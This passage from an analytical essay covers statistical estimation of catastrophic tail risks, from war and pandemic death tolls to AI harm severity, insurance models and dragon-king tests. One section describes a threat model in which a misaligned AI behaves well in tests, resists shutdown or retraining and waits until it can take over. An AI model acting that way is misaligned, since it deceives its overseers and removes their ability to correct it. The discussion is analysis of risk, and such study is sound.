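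The upper bound has also changed over time. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, a war involving the Romans could not have killed people in the Americas, while a modern war might reach anyone. The practical limit on deaths in the Three Kingdoms wars was therefore closer to the population of China and its neighbors than to that of the world. Rescaling the toll to the 2015 world population treats a regional war as though it could have become global.

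### Clauset's billion-death war

Clauset put no upper bound on his curve for interstate wars. It gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He also asked how long the world would have to wait for a war with a billion battle deaths.

Of Clauset's 95 wars, 51 exceeded 7,061 battle deaths. In a rough calculation, a power law with α = 0.53 puts about 1 in 540 of those at a billion deaths or more, which is about 1 in 1,000 of all the wars. A new war begins every 1.91 years on average, so one of this size would occur about every 1,900 years, with a median wait of about 1,300. Clauset's own median is 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance of such a war within 400 years and a 95 percent chance within 11,000.

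Clauset told the science magazine Nautilus in 2018 that nobody should use these figures as predictions. He used them to examine his assumption of *stationarity*, that the process producing wars doesn't change. If the process had been the same throughout human history, a war on this scale would probably have happened already, and none has. He concludes that the rules must have changed before the last 200 years. The upper bound partly explains why no such war has happened. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, fewer than 400 million people were alive in 1282, so no medieval war could have killed a billion. For the same reason, a curve fitted to one period can be badly wrong about another.

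### From a billion deaths to everyone

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also fitted a power law to war deaths. He estimated that each war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion battle deaths. Clauset's curve, extended to 8 billion, gives almost the same number, about 3.3 in 10,000. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both men fitted similar curves to the same wars and extended them far beyond the data.

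Equating extinction with 8 billion battle deaths is also crude, since civilians die in wars too. If half of the dead were civilians, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough, and on Clauset's curve that is about 1.4 times as likely as 8 billion.

Grilo's forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) used a different record, which covers conflicts from 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. Grilo calculated the share of the world population that died in conflicts in each of the 601 years, then fitted power laws to the worst years, repeating the fit with fewer and fewer of them. With nearly half of the years, his estimate of the yearly chance of extinction was close to that of Stephen Clare, who had put the risk from 2023 to 2099 at 0.95 percent. With only the 32 worst years, it fell to about 9 in a trillion a year.

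The estimates are easier to compare as chances per year. The conversion uses one war every two years for Braumoeller's per-war rate, Clauset's rate of one war every 1.91 years, and Cirillo and Taleb's average wait of 9.63 years between conflicts with at least 500,000 rescaled deaths.

| Extrapolation | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset's curve, extended | 8 billion battle deaths | 1 in 5,800 |
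| Braumoeller | 8 billion battle deaths | 1 in 6,700 |
| Clare | Extinction | 1 in 8,100 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve | At least 99% killed | 1 in 8,600 |
| Grilo, nearly half of all years | Extinction | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Grilo, 32 worst years | Extinction | 1 in 110 billion |

The estimates in the first five rows are close even though the data behind them are very different. All five use a slope fitted to a large part of the record, including many wars of moderate size. Grilo's last estimate differs because he uses only the very top of the record, where the slope is much steeper.

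### Which part of the tail, and wars or years

Grilo argues that the most extreme points in the tail should count most when estimating the chance of something even more extreme. In his data, the curve starts to fall abruptly once annual deaths exceed about 0.1 percent of the world population, which he considers natural because deaths can't exceed the population. But even in the worst year in his data, deaths were only about 1 percent of the population, a hundredth of that limit, so it is hard to see how the limit could have caused the drop.

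The steepness probably has a simpler cause, since the 32 worst years aren't all separate disasters. The worst of them fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), counted once for each year it lasted, may well supply most of the sample. About 30 of Grilo's 601 years have death rates above 0.6 percent, and none reaches 1 percent. Because these rates are so similar, the line fitted through them is nearly vertical. The resulting tail exponent is roughly 4, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars.

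A correction for missing records adds to the problem. Grilo divided each year's recorded deaths by the share he thinks the catalogue captured, using figures from Peter Brecke, who compiled it. Brecke called his estimate little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies the recorded deaths for the 1630s by about 12. Without it, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

Grilo also estimated each slope by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data, a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn can give substantially inaccurate exponents. His very low figure therefore deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests.

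He counts by year, however, because deaths over a long period can exceed the starting population without causing extinction, as people keep being born. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* gives the example of a pandemic that kills 1 percent of people every year for a century while births keep the population constant. Extinction happens only in a year when deaths reach 100 percent of the people alive.

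That is correct as a definition, but it doesn't justify treating years as separate draws. If a war or disease kills 60 percent of people in one year, the survivors begin the next year in the middle of the same disaster. Their chance of dying in that disaster has little to do with how often one starts in an ordinary year.

### The same method applied to pandemics

Grilo's results for pandemics are less reassuring and much less stable. He used epidemics from 1500 to 2023. He estimates, after correcting for missing records, that epidemics killed 10.3 percent of the world population in the worst year, 1520. That is about ten times the share killed in the worst year of conflict.

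Grilo's estimate of the yearly chance of extinction depends on where he starts the tail. If he includes all years with death rates above 0.2 percent, the chance is 1 in 4,900. At 1.3 percent, it rises to 1 in 1,200, and at 7.3 percent it drops to about 1 in a million. With only the two worst years, which had death rates of 10.3 and 10.1 percent, it is about 1 in 10³⁴, because a line through two such similar points is so steep that it implies practically no chance of anything larger. Grilo accepts that two points are far too few, and concludes from past data that a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction.

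For comparison, he cites a forecasting tournament on the risk that an engineered pathogen causes extinction. The median estimate works out to about 1 in 7,800 a year among domain experts and about 1 in 780,000 a year among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Both estimates fall inside the range he gets by moving the cutoff.

A reader who had processed the same data differently told Grilo that a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the highest tolls, fitted well and made the most extreme tolls much less likely. Another reader objected that the very high death tolls of the 1500s reflect Old World diseases reaching people in the Americas who had never been exposed to them. No population that large is isolated today, so the record may overstate the natural risk. The same reader worried more about human-made pathogens, which the record leaves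 out.

The record also starts too late to include the Black Death. Grilo guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion, far lower than most of his fitted curves imply, so he evidently doesn't treat them as conclusive either.

### Do wars stop growing?

If something limits the growth of wars well before they kill everyone, extending a power law overestimates the chance of a war that does. In 2004 the political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and that beyond some size governments can no longer manage the fronts, alliances and supplies. Their statistical evidence was a different slope for the largest tenth of international wars, only 13 wars.

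*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to measure escalation, defined as the ratio of one year's deaths to the previous year's. In civil wars, a rise by a factor of 10 or even 100 was about as likely as an equally large fall. How long a war lasted explained little of its final size, and models without escalation failed to produce wars as large as the real ones.

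They did find that once a civil war killed more than about 500 people in battle in a year, it tended to become less deadly the next year, which kept the largest civil wars smaller than they would otherwise have been. For wars between states, they found a persistent risk of further escalation, but the evidence is thinner because only 18 such wars in their data lasted more than a year. They therefore modeled interstate wars by adjusting the civil war pattern until it reproduced the war sizes of the past 200 years.

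This gives some support to a power law for interstate wars up to the size of the world wars. It can't establish that the same growth continues beyond that, and the growth has to stop at some point, because a war that has killed half of humanity can't double its death toll without killing everyone. Long before then, armies would run short of soldiers, weapons and reasons to continue. For war fought with conventional weapons, this is a good argument for a curve that falls steeply near the upper bound, as in the right-hand column of the table of three treatments.

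### New weapons

The argument is much weaker for weapons that keep killing without anyone's effort, such as a pathogen that spreads after the government that released it has collapsed. Cirillo and Taleb believe that humanity is now connected enough, and has the technology, to reach the upper bound on deaths, which it had never come near before. If modern weapons kill by a different mechanism, their largest disasters may not follow the curve fitted to past ones.

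Grilo replies that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, yet the tail in his data is still steep. He thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to justify raising the estimated chance of extinction from a conflict involving AI, biological or nuclear weapons by enough orders of magnitude to make it likely. Based on how a nuclear war might unfold, he estimates the chance of extinction from one at about 1 in 1.8 billion per year. He contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's figure, which he reads as 1 in 200,000 per year.

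The reply has some force against anyone who simply assumes that better weapons mean larger wars. But nuclear weapons existed for only 55 of Grilo's 601 years, and no two nuclear powers fought a nuclear war in that time, so the record is little help in estimating how many people a full nuclear exchange would kill. The frequency of past wars is still useful for estimating how often a war might create the opportunity for one, but the death toll has to be estimated by studying the weapons.

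### Averaging over models

A forecaster has to choose how to combine such different curves, and the choice affects the estimate. Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of his conflict years. Across these fits, the yearly chance of extinction had a median of zero, a mean of 0.59 percent and a 95th percentile of 5 percent.

If each model deserves some credence, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by credence. Suppose a forecaster has 99 percent credence in a model in which the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10 trillion, and 1 percent in a model in which it is 1 in 100,000. The second model contributes 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million, and the first contributes about 1 in 10 trillion. Almost all of the total, about 1 in 10 million, comes from the model the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. The weighted median would be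 1 in 10 trillion, a million times lower. The two models would contribute equally if credence in the second were about 1 in 100 million.

Defenders of the median worry that a single bad model can dominate the average, and that is a real problem in Grilo's collection. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, humanity would have had only about 4 chances in 100 trillion of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Survival alone is hard to use as evidence, since nobody would be around to record an extinction, but a model with such a high risk should also predict many years of near-extinction, and none occurred. It is better to give these models almost no credence than to take the median, which also discards high estimates that the evidence hasn't discredited.

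A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 easily passes the same test, because it gives humanity a 99.4 percent chance of surviving those 601 years. At 1 in 10 trillion, survival is practically certain, so humanity's survival is only slight evidence for one model over the other. The shape of the observed tail could in principle distinguish the models, but the steepest version of that tail seems to depend largely on one seventeenth-century war.

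## What is known about how severe AI harm is likely to be?

Researchers have fitted curves to the death tolls of wars and epidemics, but they can't estimate the frequency of the most severe AI disasters this way because nobody has recorded a series of AI disasters that each killed thousands of people. Estimates of how severe AI harm might become have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a short record of much smaller losses, expert judgement, and forecasts of how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. Insurers have begun to model AI losses, but they have to draw on the same evidence.

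### Losses so far

AI agents carry out tasks, such as editing software or dealing with customers, with little human supervision. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ask whether insurers could cover the damage agents cause. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined incident databases, lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures into an index of harmful incidents involving the most advanced AI systems. It also built an index of how much people used those systems.

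From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent in two years. The yearly number of incidents still roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. They also warn that the index combines very different kinds of harm.

The largest single losses seem to be rising too. In a well-known 2022 case, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements from Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think some of these could settle for millions or tens of millions each. They take the trend as a sign that very large losses from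 AI are becoming more likely.

Rising records are weak evidence that the stakes are rising. The largest of n losses drawn from a power law grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), even if the law never changes. Four times as many incidents make the largest loss about eight times as large at α = 0.67, and twice as large at α = 2. The step from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than either, so the stakes probably did rise. But the trend also depends on which cases are included. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites an older risk-prediction system in the Netherlands, which wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The trend is much flatter if the record starts with that case instead of a chatbot.

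The current capabilities of AI systems are a better reason to expect larger losses. Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability and safety. They also cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A system like that could cause far more damage than a chatbot that gets a refund policy wrong, but we can't estimate from this how much rarer a disaster becomes when it is ten times as large.

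Losses could also grow if one failure strikes many people at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could reach thousands of businesses on the same day. Trout and colleagues compare this to the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Counting each customer's loss as a separate incident gives a much thinner tail than counting the whole outage as one event, just as splitting wars into clashes does.

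Insurers normally sell more policies to make the average loss more predictable, but this fails when the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail. If α is 0.67, selling four times as many policies roughly doubles the typical loss per policy, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one very large loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above. That line depends on how much capital insurers have, not on a gap in the sizes of the losses.

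### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several projects, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, collect reports of harm from AI. Their entries show what kinds of harm have happened, but their severity ratings are unreliable. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because incomplete reports leave the facts uncertain.

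One study uses only the order of its severity ratings, so nobody has to say how many times worse one incident is than another. From these rankings, the researchers calculate a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, to show how concentrated each type of harm is across the severity levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the order of the harm types stayed much the same when the researchers added errors to the ratings.

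Ranking harms is reasonable when the numbers are unreliable, but it discards the size of each harm, which is needed to estimate the tail. If each incident in the worst category killed 1,000 people instead of one, the rankings would be the same but the tail would be far heavier. Incident databases are also prone to the same gaps as old lists of epidemics, since small harms often go unreported and nobody knows how many are missing.

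Losses from cyberattacks are probably the closest thing to a larger record, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 review of cyber insurance research that found comparatively few papers measuring how large the losses were. The recorded damage is also mostly money and stolen data, so its tail exponent wouldn't carry over to deaths, just as the exponent for earthquake energy doesn't carry over to earthquake deaths.

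### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

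For every risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels to show how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which are in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
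| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

An outcome can reach the catastrophic level through any of these columns, but the columns are inconsistent with each other. At the top of the substantial level, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. Trout and colleagues put U.S. losses from the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars. On the Delphi scale, that makes the attacks catastrophic by financial loss but only severe by their nearly 3,000 deaths. The CrowdStrike outage has no level because it falls in the gap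 between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The gap arose because they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some AI-related damage, such as cybercrime, already exceeds $10 billion a year.

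That correction shows that the scale also covers harm that builds up over time. One expert based a rating of AI discrimination on yearly losses across hiring, insurance and lending. Such harm could exceed $100 billion through millions of small injustices, without any single event like a war or an epidemic.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under "business as usual", in which organizations and governments continue existing practices but add no new AI-specific protections. The table below shows the five risks with the highest average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. The last column assumes "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

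| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

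The average severities are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe range from about 13 to 22 percent, so an average on a five-point scale is a poor guide to the chance of the worst outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, the experts as a group put 78.5 percent of the probability below the catastrophic level. The average severity of that portion is about 3.1, so much of it is around the substantial level. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to put at the top of the scale, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

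With mitigations, average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most where it had been high. For misalignment, it fell by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations they can't tell apart: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, the work may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to fall. The experts evidently expected smaller harms to shrink too, because moving 9.5 percentage points from the catastrophic level to the substantial one would lower average severity for dangerous capabilities by only 0.19 points, less than the 0.36 or more by which it fell.

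Five risks stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

These chances can't simply be added up. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If the risks mostly described the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

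The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The experts rated risks in their own fields, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The figures are averages across the panel, so a few very high answers can raise them a lot.

The scale's severe level runs from 100 deaths to a million, and its catastrophic level covers everything from there to human extinction. The breadth of the top level is the larger problem for judging whether extinction and casualty lines are arbitrary, because even a perfectly calibrated panel using this scale couldn't say whether a disaster that kills a million people is ten times or a thousand times as likely as one that kills a billion.

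### Forecasts at two severities

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast two sizes of disaster separately, so their answers can be used to estimate how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity rises. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now dated. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of living people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

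The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Deaths rise tenfold between the threshold for a catastrophe, 10 percent of humanity, and extinction. If a power law with exponent α held between the two severities, that rise would cut the probability by a factor of 10^α. The exponent is therefore the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is log₁₀(12/3) ≈ 0.60 for AI experts and log₁₀(2.13/0.38) ≈ 0.75 for superforecasters.

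The same calculation works for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, for which the tournament had its own groups of experts.

| Cause and group | At least 10% killed | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 1.16 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 1.73 |
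| Engineered pathogens, experts | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 1.90 |

Both groups considered a nuclear catastrophe much less likely than an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but extinction from nuclear war about a fifth as likely as extinction from AI. This makes sense if a nuclear war would do most of its killing and then stop, while a hostile AI system might keep killing until nobody was left. The pathogen row gives no usable slope because the two groups disagree so strongly.

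The exponents for AI are close to those fitted to past wars, about 0.5 to 0.7, but AI harm may not follow the same law. No observed war has killed more than 19 percent of humanity. Of the three ways to end the war curve at the world population, only the one that counts every larger toll as an extinction gives an extinction share similar to the AI experts', about 23 percent. Their answers therefore resemble a curve that doesn't slow down at all as deaths approach the whole population. The forecasters had to guess whether real AI disasters would behave that way.

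The implied exponents also have a statistical weakness, because each is calculated from the medians of two separate questions and may not match any individual forecaster's view. Suppose one forecaster gives 12 percent for a catastrophe and 0.1 percent for extinction, another gives 20 and 3 percent, and a third gives 5 percent for both. The medians are 12 and 3 percent, which imply an exponent of 0.60, but the forecasters' own exponents are about 2.1, 0.8 and 0.

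Two probabilities also can't establish the shape of a curve. A forecaster could give 12 and 3 percent because they think the probability falls steadily between the two severities, or because they expect any AI catastrophe to kill either about 15 percent of people or everyone. Researchers would have to ask the same people about several severities to tell these beliefs apart.

The Delphi study doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't distinguish severities above a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of reaching a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Combining these figures with the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities would give an exponent between 0.62 and 1.15. This shouldn't count as support for the similar AI exponents in the table, because the Delphi figure includes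 outcomes in which nobody dies, covers only one of 24 overlapping risks, and averages the answers of a different group of people.

### How researchers model AI losses

Insurers usually split a risk into how often something goes wrong and how much it costs when it does. Carpenter and colleagues start from the simplest standard model for this, the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, λ per year. Each event causes a loss, drawn from a severity distribution with an average of m. The expected loss per year is then:

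expected yearly loss = λ × m

With good records, λ and m are easy to estimate. λ is the number of past events divided by the years of observation, and m is their average loss. If no event has happened yet, the record still provides some evidence about λ. Ten years without an event would make a rate above 0.3 a year unlikely, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 5 percent. But the record provides no evidence about m, because there are no losses to average.

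Carpenter and colleagues propose to fill the gap with estimates based on hypothetical disasters. The U.S. Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of radioactive material and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

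In one of their hypothetical examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars on five lines. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down. The example doesn't include the number of deaths, which is the measure of severity, so the underwriters have to estimate it.

The proposal corrects a bias. Analysts who consider only observed events leave out everything that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1 percent chance per year and would cost $50 billion, so its expected cost is $500 million a year. An analyst who would think of such a disaster only a quarter of the time counts just $125 million on average. In the model, this mistake makes the estimated frequency of catastrophes too low, but not necessarily their estimated severity.

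Severity estimates are harder to correct. Carpenter and colleagues say that estimates of imagined losses have no "reality check". They deal with this by assuming that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which seems optimistic. Underwriters who all look to the same past disasters are likely to make the same mistake, and repeating the exercise wouldn't reveal it. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters helps guard against alarmist stories, but mainly by letting skeptical underwriters lower their frequency estimates.

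The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. Carpenter and colleagues argue that their approach can handle distributions with extreme losses. An upper bound on losses makes the average finite but, as with wars, the average then depends heavily on the untested top of the curve. If the death tolls of AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people followed a power law with α = 2, the average toll would be 2,000. If α were 0.67 and tolls were capped at the world population, the average would be about 570,000. Doubling λ doubles the expected loss, while this change in α multiplies it by almost 300. The two groups' forecasts for AI imply exponents of 0.60 and 0.75, and even that small difference changes the average by a factor of about seven.

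The model also treats disasters as independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in series, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids and transport would also hurt financial markets. Linked losses like these add up to one larger event, so ignoring the links underestimates the probability of extreme losses.

Trout and colleagues think insurers can make progress without a long record of claims. They point out that by the 1970s insurers priced the risk of nuclear power remarkably accurately with very little data. For AI, they want underwriters to rely on tests of agents' performance, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months and old claims data quickly becomes outdated. Such tests could measure how often an agent deletes the wrong files or follows instructions hidden in a malicious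 web page, which would help a great deal in estimating λ. They are much less useful for estimating m, because the cost of a rare failure depends on what the agent controls at the time, how many copies of it fail together and how quickly people can stop them. A test in a closed environment can reproduce only a small part of that.

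## Could AI harm be all or nothing?

Tests of AI agents can show how often they make small mistakes, but they could miss the most dangerous kind of system, one that behaves well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to take control of the world. Such a system would do almost no harm until it had that chance, and then the harm might be close to total. In that case, harm from loss of control would be *bimodal*, with likely outcomes clustered near no harm and near total harm.

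This idea seriously challenges the probability claim because it explains both why a gap might exist and why past disasters wouldn't show one. A system that makes plans might delay acting until it is certain to kill everyone, which an epidemic can't do.

### Why a capable system might wait

Suppose an AI system understands its own situation and has goals that conflict with human ones. Almost any such goals would be harder to achieve if people shut the system down or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. But if it resists openly and fails, people will shut it down or retrain it. Its best plan is to cooperate until it is strong enough to be confident of winning.

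Weaker systems might still try to take over and fail, causing medium-sized disasters between the two extremes. Defenders of the all-or-nothing argument reply that the range of capability between harmless and unstoppable is narrow. A system below that range can't do enough damage to frighten anyone, and one above it succeeds if it attempts a takeover. Developers may improve their systems so quickly that few are ever within the range, and a system within it would have good reason to wait until it was more capable.

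Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this view in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is a failed attempt or smaller disaster that alerts people to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

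However, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in the title with "maybe". They think a clear AI disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". If "decimates" means killing a tenth of humanity, that is about 800 million deaths, in the middle of the supposed gap. They are therefore claiming a gap for only one cause of AI harm.

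### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and other extreme events, uses the term *dragon king* for an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from the smaller ones, so that it lies off the curve they follow. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) gives the example of a material under constant load. Tiny cracks form inside it, and the energy of the sounds they emit follows a power law that stays much the same throughout the life of the sample. Then one crack grows out of control and the sample breaks, releasing many times more energy than any earlier crack. A curve fitted to the small cracks would have matched them very well and given no sign of the break. Sornette writes that such mechanisms are "not apparent otherwise from the distribution of their smaller siblings".

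A change in conditions can also add dragon kings to a system that had none. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes experiments on rats given a drug that causes seizures. At low doses, seizure sizes followed a power law. At the highest tolerable doses, the power law remained, but a separate group of very large seizures also appeared. The researchers think the high dose strengthened the coupling between neurons, so more of them fired together. Many coordinating copies of one AI model would be strongly coupled in a similar way.

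Sornette thinks dragon kings are easier to predict than other extreme events, because the process that amplifies them often leaves early signs. He looks for these signs in how a system changes over time, not in the sizes of past events. An AI takeover may be harder to predict than his other examples suggest, because an AI waiting for the right time to act would have a strong reason to hide its plans, whereas cracks in a material are not deliberately hidden.

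### How to test for one

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, start from the gaps between neighboring events. They sort the events from largest to smallest, take the natural logarithm of each size, and write x₁ for the largest logarithm, x₂ for the next, and so on. They then multiply each gap by its rank:

zₖ = k × (xₖ − xₖ₊₁)

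For the smallest event, the gap is measured from the threshold. Under a power law, every z has the same average, 1/α. The test for whether the top r events are dragon kings divides their average z by the average z of the rest. A ratio far above 1 means that the top events are too far from the others to fit the power law.

Suppose five disasters above a threshold of 1,000 deaths killed 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 10 million people. The largest has a z of 6.9 and the other four average 2.0, so the ratio is about 3.5. A power law would produce a ratio at least that high in about 8 percent of samples. Pisarenko and Sornette call the largest event a dragon king when that probability is under 10 percent, so this one barely qualifies, even though it killed 1,000 times as many people as the next largest.

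The test has so little power here because heavy tails produce wide gaps by chance. An epidemic that killed all eight billion people would be about 58 times as deadly as the Black Death. If α is 0.62, as Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, a power law without an upper bound produces a gap at least that wide between the two deadliest events about 8 percent of the time, so even extinction would hardly stand out statistically from earlier epidemics.

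The results also depend on which test researchers use and how they set it up. Pisarenko and Sornette found that London was too large for the power law that other British cities follow, but only when they compared its lead over the second city with at least five of the gaps between lower-ranked cities. In Russia, the same test identified Moscow and Saint Petersburg as dragon kings, but another test in the paper identified no dragon kings.

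Dragon kings are also hard to detect when several are about the same size, because the gap between them is small and a test on the largest finds nothing. For such clusters, Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, recommend fitting a *mixture model*, which combines a power law with a separate bump at the top, and testing whether the bump improves the fit by more than chance would. They applied this to radiation released in nuclear accidents and found a cluster of four: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident in 1957. The p-value was 0.01 for the 15 largest releases and 0.06 for the 20 largest. Several other tests missed the cluster, as Wheatley and Sornette expected, because those tests are weak when outliers lie close together.

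Wheatley and Sornette's result for epidemics is less convincing. They found that 14 outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths were too large for the curve, but they had fitted the curve to smaller outbreaks from 1960 to 2015, and 13 of the 14 happened before 1960. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics had improved in the meantime, so the result may show only that large epidemics became rarer, not that they had a different mechanism. They themselves warn that a wrong baseline can produce false dragon kings.

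These tests work only if the suspected dragon king is already in the data. Nobody has recorded an AI takeover, so there is nothing to test. If 1 in 1,000 AI disasters belonged to a separate cluster, a record of 100 disasters would have about a 90 percent chance of including none from that cluster. Extreme value theory doesn't help either. Wheatley and Sornette point out that its theorems don't apply when a separate mass of probability sits in the far tail.

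### Perrier's tipping point

In Perrier's toy model, the loss is zero until a control parameter c passes a critical value c* and the system abruptly shifts. Perrier also tries to connect this shift to the tail of the losses. In the model, x is the state of the system, for instance how far its behavior has moved from what its developers intended.

Perrier assumes that above c*, the state x is proportional to (c − c*) raised to a power m, and that the loss is x raised to a power p. In his main example, m is 1/2. The loss is greater than some amount y whenever:

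c > c* + C × y^(1/(mp))

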